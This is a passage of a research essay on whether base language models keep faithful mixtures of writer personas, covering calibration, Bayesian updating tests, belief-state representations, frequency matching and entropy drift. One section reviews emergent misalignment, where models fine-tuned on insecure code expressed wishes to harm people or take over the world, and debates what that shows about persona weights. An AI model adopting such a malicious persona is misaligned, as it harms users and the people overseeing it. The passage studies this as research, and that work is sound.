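When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0%. When all the errors of a given type followed one false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% after controlling for the length of the solutions. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, tested on new problems, showed a similar pattern, with shares of 54.5–56.8% for random errors and 49.3–50.7% for errors that followed one rule.

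Training therefore favoured correct solutions only when the errors were unpredictable. A model can learn one general method that solves every problem correctly, but it has to memorise each random error separately. It can learn a consistent false rule in the same way as the correct one, and then frequency matters more. The models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when it supplied 80%. Another consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, was an exception, with correct solutions having a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

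The sum over errors is also relevant to the forum puzzle. Suppose half of all writers answer a question correctly and the other half make ten different mistakes equally often. A model that matches these frequencies assigns probability 0.5 to the right answer and 0.05 to each mistake. Its top answer is right even though half the writers are wrong, so a model that imitates many people can be more accurate than a typical one of them. The model would still be miscalibrated, because on questions like this the answers it assigns probability 0.5 would always be right. If the wrong half all made the same mistake, that mistake would tie with the right answer at 0.5.

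Many people repeat the same popular misconceptions, so these resemble a consistent rule more than random errors. If Krestnikov's results carry over from small models and math problems to web text, training on log loss does little to make a base model assign more probability to the truth than to a popular misconception, unless the context suggests that the writer is likely to get it right.

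## Whether calibration can tell a kept mixture from an averaged one

A test on single answers can measure how much probability a model gives to a popular mistake, but not whether the model distinguishes writers who make the mistake from writers who don't. That distinction only affects predictions about what the same writer will say next.

### Three kinds of writer

Suppose each document in a corpus is a survey in which one writer answers two yes/no questions. Enthusiasts write 60% of the surveys and answer "yes" with probability 0.9. Waverers write 30% and answer "yes" with probability 0.5. Refusers write the other 10% and never answer "yes". Each writer answers the two questions independently. The probability that the first answer is "yes" is then

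$$0.6\times0.9+0.3\times0.5+0.1\times0=0.69$$

If a model keeps the mixture, it updates each group's weight after the first answer. A "yes" rules out refusers, raises the weight of enthusiasts to 0.54/0.69 = 0.78 and leaves 0.22 for waverers, so the probability of a second "yes" rises to 0.81. A "no" lowers the weight of enthusiasts to 0.19 and raises the weights of waverers to 0.48 and refusers to 0.32, so the probability of "yes" on the second question falls to 0.42.

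An averaging model treats every survey as the work of one average writer and always gives "yes" a probability of 0.69.

| | Kept mixture | Averaging model |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" on the first question | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Yes" after a "yes" | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| "Yes" after a "no" | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Surveys with two "yes" answers | 56% | 48% |
| Surveys with one of each | 26% | 43% |
| Surveys with two "no" answers | 18% | 10% |
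| Average loss on the second answer | 0.543 nats | 0.619 nats |

Both models are perfectly calibrated on both questions, so calibration can't tell them apart. The first model's predictions of 0.81 and 0.42 come true 81% and 42% of the time, and 69% of all second answers are "yes", as the averaging model predicts.

The loss does differ between them, by 0.076 nats, which is the amount of information the first answer carries about the second. But a researcher with only the averaging model couldn't tell that a lower loss was possible.

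Joint predictions are more informative, since a researcher can sample surveys from a single model and compare them with real ones. The averaging model produces far too many surveys with one "yes" and one "no", and the discrepancy grows as surveys get longer. With ten questions, about 10% of real surveys would contain only "no" answers, compared with 8 in a million from the averaging model.

A calibration test can detect the same fault if it sorts the surveys by their first answer. The averaging model then gives "yes" a probability of 0.69 in both groups, although 81% of one group and 42% of the other answer "yes". Most calibration benchmarks can't be sorted this way because they score each question separately against an answer key and have no record of how one person answered several questions.

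A model may give the right probability for every pair of answers and still have the wrong kinds of writer. Suppose a model has only two kinds, equally common, one answering "yes" with probability 0.981 and the other with probability 0.399. It would match the kept mixture on every line of the table. The difference appears only at a third question, where the true probability of "no" after two "no" answers is 0.76 and this model gives 0.60. In general, identifying the weights and rates of $k$ kinds of writer takes $2k-1$ answers per writer, so three kinds take five answers.

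### Ignorance and disagreement

A single probability of 0.69 is ambiguous in another way. Perhaps 69% of the people who answer a question say "yes". Or perhaps everyone agrees on the answer, and "yes" is correct for 69% of the questions the model can't distinguish from this one. The model is calibrated either way, but it matches the frequency of answers to the question only in the first case, because in the second that frequency is always 0 or 1.

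*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) measures the extra error in the second case, known as the grouping loss, by collecting two independent answers to each question and training the model to predict both, with the first answer visible while it predicts the second. The paper compares this to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. If people disagree and the model has learned the proportions, seeing one person's answer doesn't help it predict the next person's, and the probability of "yes" stays at 0.69. If everyone agrees but the model hasn't learned on which answer, seeing one "yes" raises the probability to 1.

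Let $\hat p(y\mid x)$ be the probability the model gives to answer $y$ on question $x$, and let $\hat p(y\mid y,x)$ be the probability it gives to $y$ after seeing one person answer $y$. Johnson and colleagues prove that, if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the average squared gap between $\hat p(y\mid x)$ and the true frequency equals the average of

$$\hat V(y\mid x)=\hat p(y\mid x)\,\bigl[\hat p(y\mid y,x)-\hat p(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

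This is 0.69 × (0.69 − 0.69) = 0 with pure disagreement and 0.69 × (1 − 0.69) = 0.214 with pure ignorance. The model can therefore estimate its distance from the true frequencies, even though nobody observes them directly.

In the survey example, a model that keeps the mixture should let the first answer affect the second, because the same person answers both questions. Here the two answers to the question come from different people, so any such effect is a sign of the model's ignorance.

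Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs, each labeled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. Their best pair-trained network estimated its squared error at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. An ensemble of eight ordinary networks, which estimates uncertainty from how much its members differ, estimated 0.014 when the actual error was 0.053.

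The researchers then made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image. The ensemble's predictions moved much further from the true frequencies, raising its actual error to 0.148. Its ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.03, and its estimate of its own error stayed at 0.014. The pair-trained network estimated its own error at 0.153, and its actual error was 0.150.

Johnson and colleagues also trained a small transformer on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were randomly chosen true statements, such as that the digit is even or that it is spelled a certain way. Many answers are correct, so a low probability need not mean ignorance. They measured confidence with the ratio $\hat p(y\mid x)/\hat p(y\mid y,x)$. In the yes/no example, this ratio is 1 for pure disagreement and 0.69 for pure ignorance. For a calibrated model, one minus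 the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of statements that the true process would never produce.

The limit mostly held for statements about the first 3,000 digits, and filtering by this ratio allowed more answers with fewer errors than the other methods tested. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, so calibration over pairs of long texts is evidently hard. In rare cases the ratio exceeded 10,000, usually because the first sampled answer was malformed.

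This method requires training on pairs of independent answers, which ordinary pretraining text rarely contains. A forum thread may include many people's answers to one question, but later writers have usually read the earlier answers. When an existing base model is shown one person's answer, the change in its predictions therefore reflects both what it infers about the question and what it has learned about how people influence each other.

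### Whether models update as a mixture should

Several research teams have tested updating directly, using data simple enough to calculate the right predictions. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained small transformers on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from one coin, drawn at random from a bag of coins with evenly spaced biases. The researchers compared the networks' loss at each position with the calculated loss of a perfect predictor.

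Simplex (2025) gives the example of a bag with 29 coins, whose probabilities of heads run from 1/30 to 29/30. If the coin in use is fair, an averaging model predicts 50% heads at every flip and has a loss of exactly 1 bit per flip, the lowest possible for a fair coin. A model that keeps the mixture also starts at 50%, but after one head it shifts weight towards coins that favour heads and raises its prediction to 66%. Its average loss on the second flip is 1.07 bits. It takes many flips for the weight to concentrate on roughly fair coins and the loss to fall back towards 1 bit.

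The trained networks showed this temporary rise in loss, and the rise was larger when the bag held more coins, both in theory and in the experiments. This is strong evidence of a kept mixture, because the networks did worse on the fair coin in the way that lowers average loss over the whole bag. Averaged over all 29 coins, using the first flip lowers the loss on the second by 0.049 nats. The experiment is weaker evidence about rare sources, since all the coins were equally common.

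Nobody knows the right weights for large pretrained models, but some properties should hold whatever the weights are. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested one of these, the martingale property. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a model's prediction for the next item should equal its prediction for any later item, averaged over the ways it might fill in the items between. In the survey example, the kept mixture predicts 0.81 after a "yes" and 0.42 after a "no". Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average 0.69 × 0.81 + 0.31 × 0.42 = 0.69, the same as its prediction for the first question.

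Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company has a language model generate results for the other 50, one patient at a time, and repeats this many times. The generated results contain no new evidence, so they shouldn't change the model's average prediction. If they do, the model is treating its own output as new evidence.

Failing this test is evidence that a model does not keep a mixture of sources that each produce independent answers. Passing is only weak evidence that it does, because a model that averages the sources also passes by predicting 0.69 at every step. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that if a model's probabilities never depend on the order of the data, however long the sequence, its outputs match those of *some* mixture of such sources. That mixture can have the wrong weights or contain only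 one source.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 in two sizes, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. In the simplest task, they gave a model 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads and had it generate 25 or 100 more. They compared its output with intervals from a Bayesian model that started with all biases equally likely.

Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the intervals, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models left the intervals more often. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

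The failures over long sequences are less damaging than they may seem because small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues point this out, and kept most generated sequences short for this reason. They also suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3 on coin flips, so the worst results may be weak evidence about base models.

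Another of their tests can detect an averaging model. After only a few flips, a kept mixture still has substantial weight on coins with different biases, so some of its continuations should contain many heads and others few. An averaging model's continuations would vary only by chance. The mixture's spread should shrink at a known Bayesian rate as the model sees more flips. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came close to that rate. Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 reduced their uncertainty too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips.

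*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that language models fail exact tests of this kind but argues that the failures raise average loss only slightly. For example, if the correct probability is 0.7 and a model gives 0.65 or 0.75 depending on the order of the examples, it fails the test, but its average loss rises by 0.006 nats.

Qwen2.5 models were compared with Bayesian predictors on random sequences. After 256 flips of a biased coin, the 7B model's loss was 0.020 bits per prediction higher than the Bayesian predictor's, and the 14B model's was 0.011 bits higher. Both scores include a small adjustment that keeps any probability from being close to zero. The 7B model was also tested after only four draws from a set of four symbols. Its predictions, averaged over different orders of the draws, were much closer to the Bayesian predictor's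 than to those of a predictor that copies the observed frequencies, which gives zero probability to any symbol it hasn't seen.

Order sometimes has a larger effect. On factual questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence, averaging over different passage orders lowered the loss of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 0.104 nats per token, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 0.010.

Chlon and colleagues make a good case that the martingale failures don't rule out approximately Bayesian updating. But their comparison with a Bayesian predictor is a poor test of faithful weights. After 256 flips, almost any starting weights lead to nearly the same prediction. The predictor's starting weights were also a standard mathematical choice, unrelated to the models' training text.

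### Insecure code and base rates

In experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. According to the persona selection model, the code is evidence about the character writing it, and fine-tuning gives more weight to malicious characters.

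A commenter on the persona selection model objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know any better, and competent saboteurs are rare, so someone who writes insecure code is very unlikely to be malicious. If fine-tuning on such code had left the models harmless, supporters could have said that the models had correctly inferred carelessness. The commenter wanted predictions made before the results were known.

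A defender of the theory replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. A user asks for help with a short piece of code, and the response adds a vulnerability for no apparent reason. The defender estimated that about a sixth of the examples insert an unrequested command that gives every user of the computer full access to a file. Another example uses a function whose documentation warns in a red box against using it on untrusted data. The critic answered that programmers do such things every day out of laziness.

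The defender also argued that the fine-tuned models should be compared with the same models before fine-tuning. Malicious behaviour is still rare in the fine-tuned models, but the theory predicts only that fine-tuning makes it more common.

A calculation helps to separate the two arguments. Suppose there are 200 careless programmers for every malicious one, and that a careless programmer would write a given insecure answer with probability 0.1 and a malicious one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule,

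$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{code})}{P(\text{careless}\mid\text{code})}=\frac{1}{200}\times\frac{0.5}{0.1}=\frac{1}{40}$$

One example raises the chance of malice about fivefold, as the defender would expect, but only to 2.4%, which is consistent with the critic's view. After five independent examples by the same writer, the odds are 3,125 to 200 and the chance of malice is 94%. Base rates therefore matter much less when a model sees many examples, if each one is more typical of malice than of carelessness. If the examples were even slightly more typical of carelessness, further examples would make malice less likely.

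So the critic's argument works only if the whole fine-tuning set counts as weak evidence. If it does, and the weights are faithful, the model should remain almost entirely harmless. Strong misalignment would then suggest that malicious characters have more than their proper weight, or that fine-tuning isn't a Bayesian update. The defender's argument doesn't depend on the starting weight, because it rests on how much fine-tuning changes the odds. It is therefore a reasonable defence of the persona selection model, but it also means that emergent misalignment is no evidence that the weights are faithful.

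Researchers also can't infer the original weight from the amount of misalignment unless they know how strongly the fine-tuning counts. Another commenter noted that developers usually choose training settings that make each fine-tuning document count for more than a pretraining document.

A related experiment supports the idea that the models infer character. When the user's request asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. A helpful programmer and a malicious one would both comply with such a request, so the code no longer distinguishes them. The critic also admitted that the archaic bird names, which led a model to answer as if it were the 19th century, were harder to explain away. Both results concern how strongly the evidence favours one character over another, and they would look much the same whether or not the starting weights were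 faithful.

In another experiment, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the eventual assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. A model that kept a faithful mixture would shift in these directions, but so would one that exaggerated or understated every change in frequency in the pretraining text.

One commenter proposed an experiment that could test the proportions. Researchers would train a model on documents about two fictional assistants, John and Sam, who both like the beach. John also likes football, and Sam likes basketball. They would then fine-tune the model to like the beach and see which sport it prefers. Liking the beach fits both characters equally well, so this fine-tuning shouldn't change their relative weights. If there were three times as many documents about John as about Sam, and the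 two sets were otherwise alike, a model that kept a faithful mixture would choose football about 75% of the time. A model that always chose football would reflect which character was more common, but not the proportions.

### Mixtures in outputs and parts in networks

The mixture formula constrains only a model's outputs, and the survey example shows how a network could satisfy it without storing any weights. Suppose a writer has answered "yes" $k$ times out of $n$. With weights $w_s$ and "yes" rates $r_s$, the probability of another "yes" is

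$$\frac{\sum_s w_s\,r_s^{\,k+1}(1-r_s)^{n-k}}{\sum_s w_s\,r_s^{\,k}(1-r_s)^{n-k}}$$

This depends only on $k$ and $n$, so a network could count the answers and look up the result in a memorised table, without representing enthusiasts, waverers or refusers. It would have the same loss and joint predictions as a network that tracked all three weights. Tests of outputs, including the martingale test and the coin experiments, can't distinguish the two networks.

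Chlon and colleagues found evidence of such counting. A linear function of Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations recovered the counts in a sequence of coin flips almost perfectly. To check whether the model used this information, they took a small part of the activations from one prompt and inserted it into the model's processing of another prompt with different counts. This moved the prediction 85–88% of the way to the model's prediction for the first prompt. Inserting random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore uses a running summary of the data, which is different from a set of weights on sources.

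Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the weights themselves. They trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models. Even a perfect predictor can't observe the current state of such a process, so it needs a belief state, a list of probabilities for the possible states that it updates after each token. If $\eta$ is the current belief state and $T^{(x)}$ is the matrix of probabilities of emitting token $x$ and moving to each state, the updated belief state is

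$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, as in the survey example, except that the hidden state can change with every token.

One of the processes had three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The belief states that can occur form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's activations, a list of 64 numbers, to the correct belief states, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the outputs collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle, so the map wasn't imposing the shape on arbitrary data.

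Another process, more relevant to averaging, produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was. A network could therefore discard the first bit without hurting its prediction of the second, but it would then be unable to predict the third. Riechers and colleagues point out that, in general, merging two belief states with the same next-token prediction makes later predictions worse.

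The trained network represented such states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states ($R^2=0.95$), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). Shai and colleagues could not distinguish all the belief states in the last layer, where only the next-token prediction is needed, but they could when they combined the activations of all the layers. A researcher who examined only the last layer might wrongly conclude that the network had averaged the states.

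These results concern small networks and artificial processes. Simplex suggests that belief states could include beliefs about which source is active, and compares sources to personas, but there is no known list of sources for web text to check a large model's activations against. A linear map also shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, researchers need an intervention like that of Chlon and colleagues.

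Some interventions on large models do involve character. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, researchers found an internal feature that was more active than in the original model. The bad behaviour increased when they strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it. The same feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This is good evidence that fine-tuning used something the model had learned from other people's writing. But the feature seems to stand for a trait that many characters share. Other researchers have broken down a direction for "evil" into narrower features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. A model could build its characters from such shared traits, and then no single part's activity would measure the weight of one writer.

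## Whether base models reproduce frequencies when many continuations are right

Frequency matching is easier to test when many continuations are right, because even a model that knows everything then has to spread its probability.

### What counts as a match

After the text "Pick a random number from 1 to 100:", a model that matches frequencies should give each number a probability equal to the share of writers who put it there. These shares need not be equal, because people are poor at choosing randomly. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, asked ten volunteers to play a game in which the best strategy is to pick heads or tails at random. Only 7% of the volunteers' 100-choice sequences passed a statistical test for randomness, compared with 98% of computer-generated sequences.

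A uniform distribution is the right standard only if the text records a real random process, such as lottery results or the output of a program. A probability stated in the prompt may not match how often writers use each continuation, because a novelist who gives a patient a 1% chance of survival may well let the patient live. A model whose outputs don't follow a stated probability is a bad random number generator, but it may still match the frequencies in human writing. None of the studies below checked this by counting the continuations in a training corpus.

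### Stated probabilities

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, asked 12 models for random numbers from named distributions, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. They label the results from before their own fine-tuning "Base", but all 12 models were already post-trained, so none of the results are for base models in the usual sense.

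The models' numbers were often far from the requested distributions. The researchers fine-tuned small adapters on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families. One training method gave the model the correct probability of every possible next token. The other applied the ordinary cross-entropy loss to numbers sampled from the requested distribution. Both reduced the error by a median factor of two to four and did about equally well with the same number of training steps.

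The second method resembles pretraining on a corpus that contains real random draws. Its success suggests that models trained with log loss learn to match frequencies when the text contains them, and that the original failures weren't due to limited capacity. The fine-tuning didn't worsen most models' loss on ordinary text, but it hurt their performance on school math problems.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 frontier models on 15 distributions. When each draw was a separate request, 10 of the models failed on every distribution.

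Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) did include true base models in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They stated the probabilities of two or five options in the prompt, drew 200 answers from each model, and measured the total variation distance from the stated distribution, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. On a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers, every base model was within 0.18 of the target. The table gives the distances for the uneven targets. Its last column gives the distance for a sampler that ignores the stated probabilities and chooses evenly among the options.

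| Stated probabilities (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 40, 10, 0, 10, 40 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 50, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

With five options, the base models did little or no better than the even sampler. Over all five targets, that sampler would average 0.18, or about 0.20 once we include the chance error from drawing only 200 answers. The three base models averaged 0.19 to 0.20. (Their instruction-tuned versions did worse.)

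Coin flips give similar results. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, used prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. When they added a sentence stating how often the coin lands on heads, the base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, whatever the stated figure. Larger models in the Pythia family did no better than small ones. A model that always gives heads 70% will match a stated figure of 70%, so the good scores in the first row of the table may be partly luck.

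The preference for heads could itself be frequency matching, if writers mention heads more often than tails. Gupta and colleagues note that some models have no single token for "tails", which suggests the word is less common in the text used to build their vocabularies.

Example flips in the prompt improved predictions much more than descriptions of the coin's bias did. As few as three flips brought Llama 3.1 8B's predictions noticeably closer to the true bias, although they didn't fully match it even after 100. When Gupta and colleagues changed a coin's bias from 75% to 25% halfway through 100 flips, the models' predictions roughly followed a Bayesian rule that gives older flips less weight. It makes sense that a model of text would learn more from examples, because a list of results usually continues much as it began, whereas few writers follow a sentence about a coin's bias with the result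 of a real flip.

Lovering and colleagues tested eight base models on sentences in which someone draws a marble from a bag with, for example, 17 red and 99 blue marbles. They measured the distance between the models' probabilities for the two colours and the correct ones. The average distance was between 0.47 and 0.60, which is no better than always choosing the more common colour (0.47).

These scores may overstate the base models' error. The sentence can continue with many words other than a colour, and the models gave the two colours a combined probability of only 0.30 to 0.54. The measure counts the shortfall from 1 as error. If the correct split is 34% to 66%, a model that matches that ratio exactly but gives the two colours only 0.38 in total is still 0.46 away from the target.

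The marble errors were also larger when one of the two numbers was much more common than the other in a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. Lovering and colleagues attribute this pattern to how often the numbers appear in the training text. But a model that ignored the numbers would also make its largest errors when the two numbers are far apart, so it would show the same pattern if small numbers are more common than large ones.

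The same base models did much better when a sentence described drawing a whole number from a short interval with equal probabilities. They gave their top number 28% of the probability on average, close to the 23% it would get in a perfect match. Equal probabilities are also the only target a model can match without using any stated probabilities, as long as it knows which options are allowed.

### Rare sentences

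Nobody knows the true probability of a sentence in natural language. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by having one language model define a language for others to learn. They trained a GPT-2-medium network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language in which every sentence has a known probability. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others. For each sentence $x$, the error was

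$$\text{error}(x)=\log p_M(x)-\log p_L(x)$$

where $p_L$ is the true probability and $p_M$ the new model's. The new models gave most sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences.

Some shortfall is inevitable, because this error, averaged over sentences from the language, equals minus the KL divergence and is therefore negative for every imperfect model. Rare sentences also tend to be longer, which gives a model more tokens to get wrong. The missing probability didn't go to common sentences, since the new models didn't give those too much. But when the researchers damaged sentences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, the model they tested gave the badly damaged ones too much probability.

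Limited capacity can't explain this, because one of the new models had the same architecture as the model that defined the language and could in principle have reproduced the language exactly. Sparse data explains at least part of it. After about five passes through its training sentences, that model gave them almost exactly the right probabilities, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences. With 30 million training sentences the errors were smaller, although the improvement eventually levelled off.

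These were small models trained on little text by current standards. The most relevant newer measurements concern long texts, where a related problem appears.

### Long texts

A model that gives too much probability to malformed text will sometimes generate it and then have to continue from it. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.001, at every position, to tokens that no writer would use there. On human text, this error adds about 0.001 nats per token to the loss and barely shows on a reliability diagram. But small errors add up during generation, as in the coin-flip tests of Falck and colleagues, and 63% of the model's 1,000-token texts will contain at least one such token.

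A general bound makes the same point. If a model's divergence from the true distribution is $\varepsilon$ nats per token, the probability that a text of $T$ tokens has some property $A$ satisfies

$$\bigl|P_{\text{model}}(A)-P_{\text{true}}(A)\bigr|\le\sqrt{T\varepsilon/2}$$

With an error of 0.0001 nats per token, a property of 1,000-token texts could still be up to 22 percentage points too common or too rare. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound exceeds 1 and so places no limit on the difference in frequency.

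*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* uses this kind of bound to explain a fault in 2019 models, which were more uncertain about the next token in long texts they generated than in real text. GPT-2's perplexity on real text was 23.7, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 24 equally likely tokens. In long texts it generated itself, the figure rose to 61.2. Its entropy there was about 0.95 nats per token higher than its loss on real text.

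The same paper proves that such a gap leaves room to lower the loss. The adjustment is to raise the probability of every whole text to the same power and rescale:

$$q(\text{text})\propto p(\text{text})^{1+\alpha}$$

The value of $\alpha$ that minimises the loss also makes the entropy of generated text equal to the loss. But the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, so a network that predicts one token at a time can't easily do it. It may also lower the loss very little, since for a gap as large as GPT-2's the theorem guarantees a reduction of only about 0.004 nats per token. This fits the by-product view that training removes only the kinds of miscalibration that are easy to correct.

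Much larger models have the same fault. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* tested 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model continued 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a programming solution, and was also given the task or writing prompt if there was one. Entropy rose as the generated text got longer, while the models' loss on the human versions stayed flat or fell slightly.

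Increasing model size did very little to close the gap between entropy and loss on articles and stories. The gap shrank roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.05 on these texts and −0.3 on code, so making a model 100 times larger reduces the gap by about 20% on articles and stories and 75% on code.

The paper's explanation for this is sparse data. In its simplified model, a text goes off track when the generator produces a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i^{a}$, the chance of producing such a token after training on $m$ tokens is proportional to

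$$m^{1/a-1}$$

For code, $a$ is about 1.5, so 1,000 times as much data makes these tokens ten times rarer. For ordinary text, $a$ is close to 1. At $a=1.1$, the same increase in data reduces their frequency by less than half, because a larger corpus keeps introducing new rare items. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors about birthdays depends on the same quantity, the share of items seen exactly once. The measured trends are close to these predictions, but they come from only three datasets.

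The drift appears even at temperature 1, so the sampling method doesn't cause it. Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy but raises the loss on human text. The next-token probabilities then match human frequencies less well, especially for rare continuations. The paper proves that a model could in theory match its entropy to its loss, without raising the loss, by accounting for how uncertain the rest of the text would become after each possible token. But this would require a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary, which is impractical.

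None of this conflicts with good next-token calibration on human text, because a few hundred tokens of a model's own writing may form a context unlike any in the corpus.

### Survey answers

Surveys provide known frequencies for questions on which people disagree. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to opinion questions with those of the US public. Four were base models, two from OpenAI and two from AI21 Labs. Researchers usually take the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, as on exam questions, and rescale them to sum to one.

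A survey question, like a request for a random number, is an imperfect test of frequency matching. Survey respondents are a different group from the people who write online, and web pages that contain a survey question probably report overall percentages more often than one person's answer.

The broadest results come from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, who tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and each prompt describes the group of people who answered. Their score is based on the formula

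$$S=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where TVD is total variation distance, $P$ is the distribution of human answers, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ an even choice. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even choice scores 0.

The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, which is like predicting a 53% to 47% split when people split 70% to 30%. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 13.3, and Gemma 3 4B scored slightly below zero. Scores generally rose with size for both base and tuned models.

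The best post-trained model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, but this score isn't directly comparable with those of the base models. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for the base models but asked the post-trained models to write out percentages, which they found works better for those models.

Base models beat their tuned versions on the questions that divided people most. The crossover came at about 80% of the maximum possible entropy, which for a question with two options is a split of roughly 76% to 24%. This is weak evidence that base models' predictions track how opinion divides, because a model that always predicted a nearly even split would also do well on these questions and badly on those where people agree.

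*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compares the answers of 43 models with real survey results and with an even split across the options. Jang and colleagues, citing this work, note that reordering the options alone moves the models' answers towards an even split. We would expect this if the models partly choose by position or letter. For instance, if a model always gives the first option 60%, whatever the question, each answer has the same average probability over all possible orders.

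The prompt accounts for some of the base models' poor results. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) had models answer survey questions by number, and base models gave invalid answers much more often than tuned ones, although their prompt ended with "My response number is". *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models matched or outperformed their base versions on 94 tasks about real-world distributions, and that tuning raised the score from zero on some of these tasks. A model that scores zero may have learned the distribution but misinterpreted the prompt. Using only the probabilities of the answer letters avoids invalid answers, but the result may depend on a small part of the model's distribution, as in the marble test.

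Capacity again seems to be a smaller problem. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) measured how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to make a model's answers match the public's. For the base version of Llama 2 7B, this distance fell from 0.173 to 0.106 after fine-tuning on survey data. For the chat version, it fell from 0.308 to 0.109. The same network can therefore represent human answers much better than it does after pretraining alone. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that models fine-tuned in a similar way did slightly worse on new questions than on new countries, so some of the remaining error may come from not knowing how people answer a particular question.

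## What the loss of calibration after post-training shows

OpenAI published calibration curves for GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training. The expected calibration error rose about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074. Both scores pool all four answer options, which can halve the error, so the post-trained model's gap between confidence and accuracy on its top answers may have been about 0.15.

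RLHF made little difference to GPT-4's exam results, so post-training changed the probabilities much more than it changed how often the answers were right.

If base models keep a faithful mixture of continuations, post-training might reduce calibration by favouring one persona over the others. But it could also do so by sharpening the whole distribution, or by turning the model's outputs into something other than predictions.

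### Other models before and after

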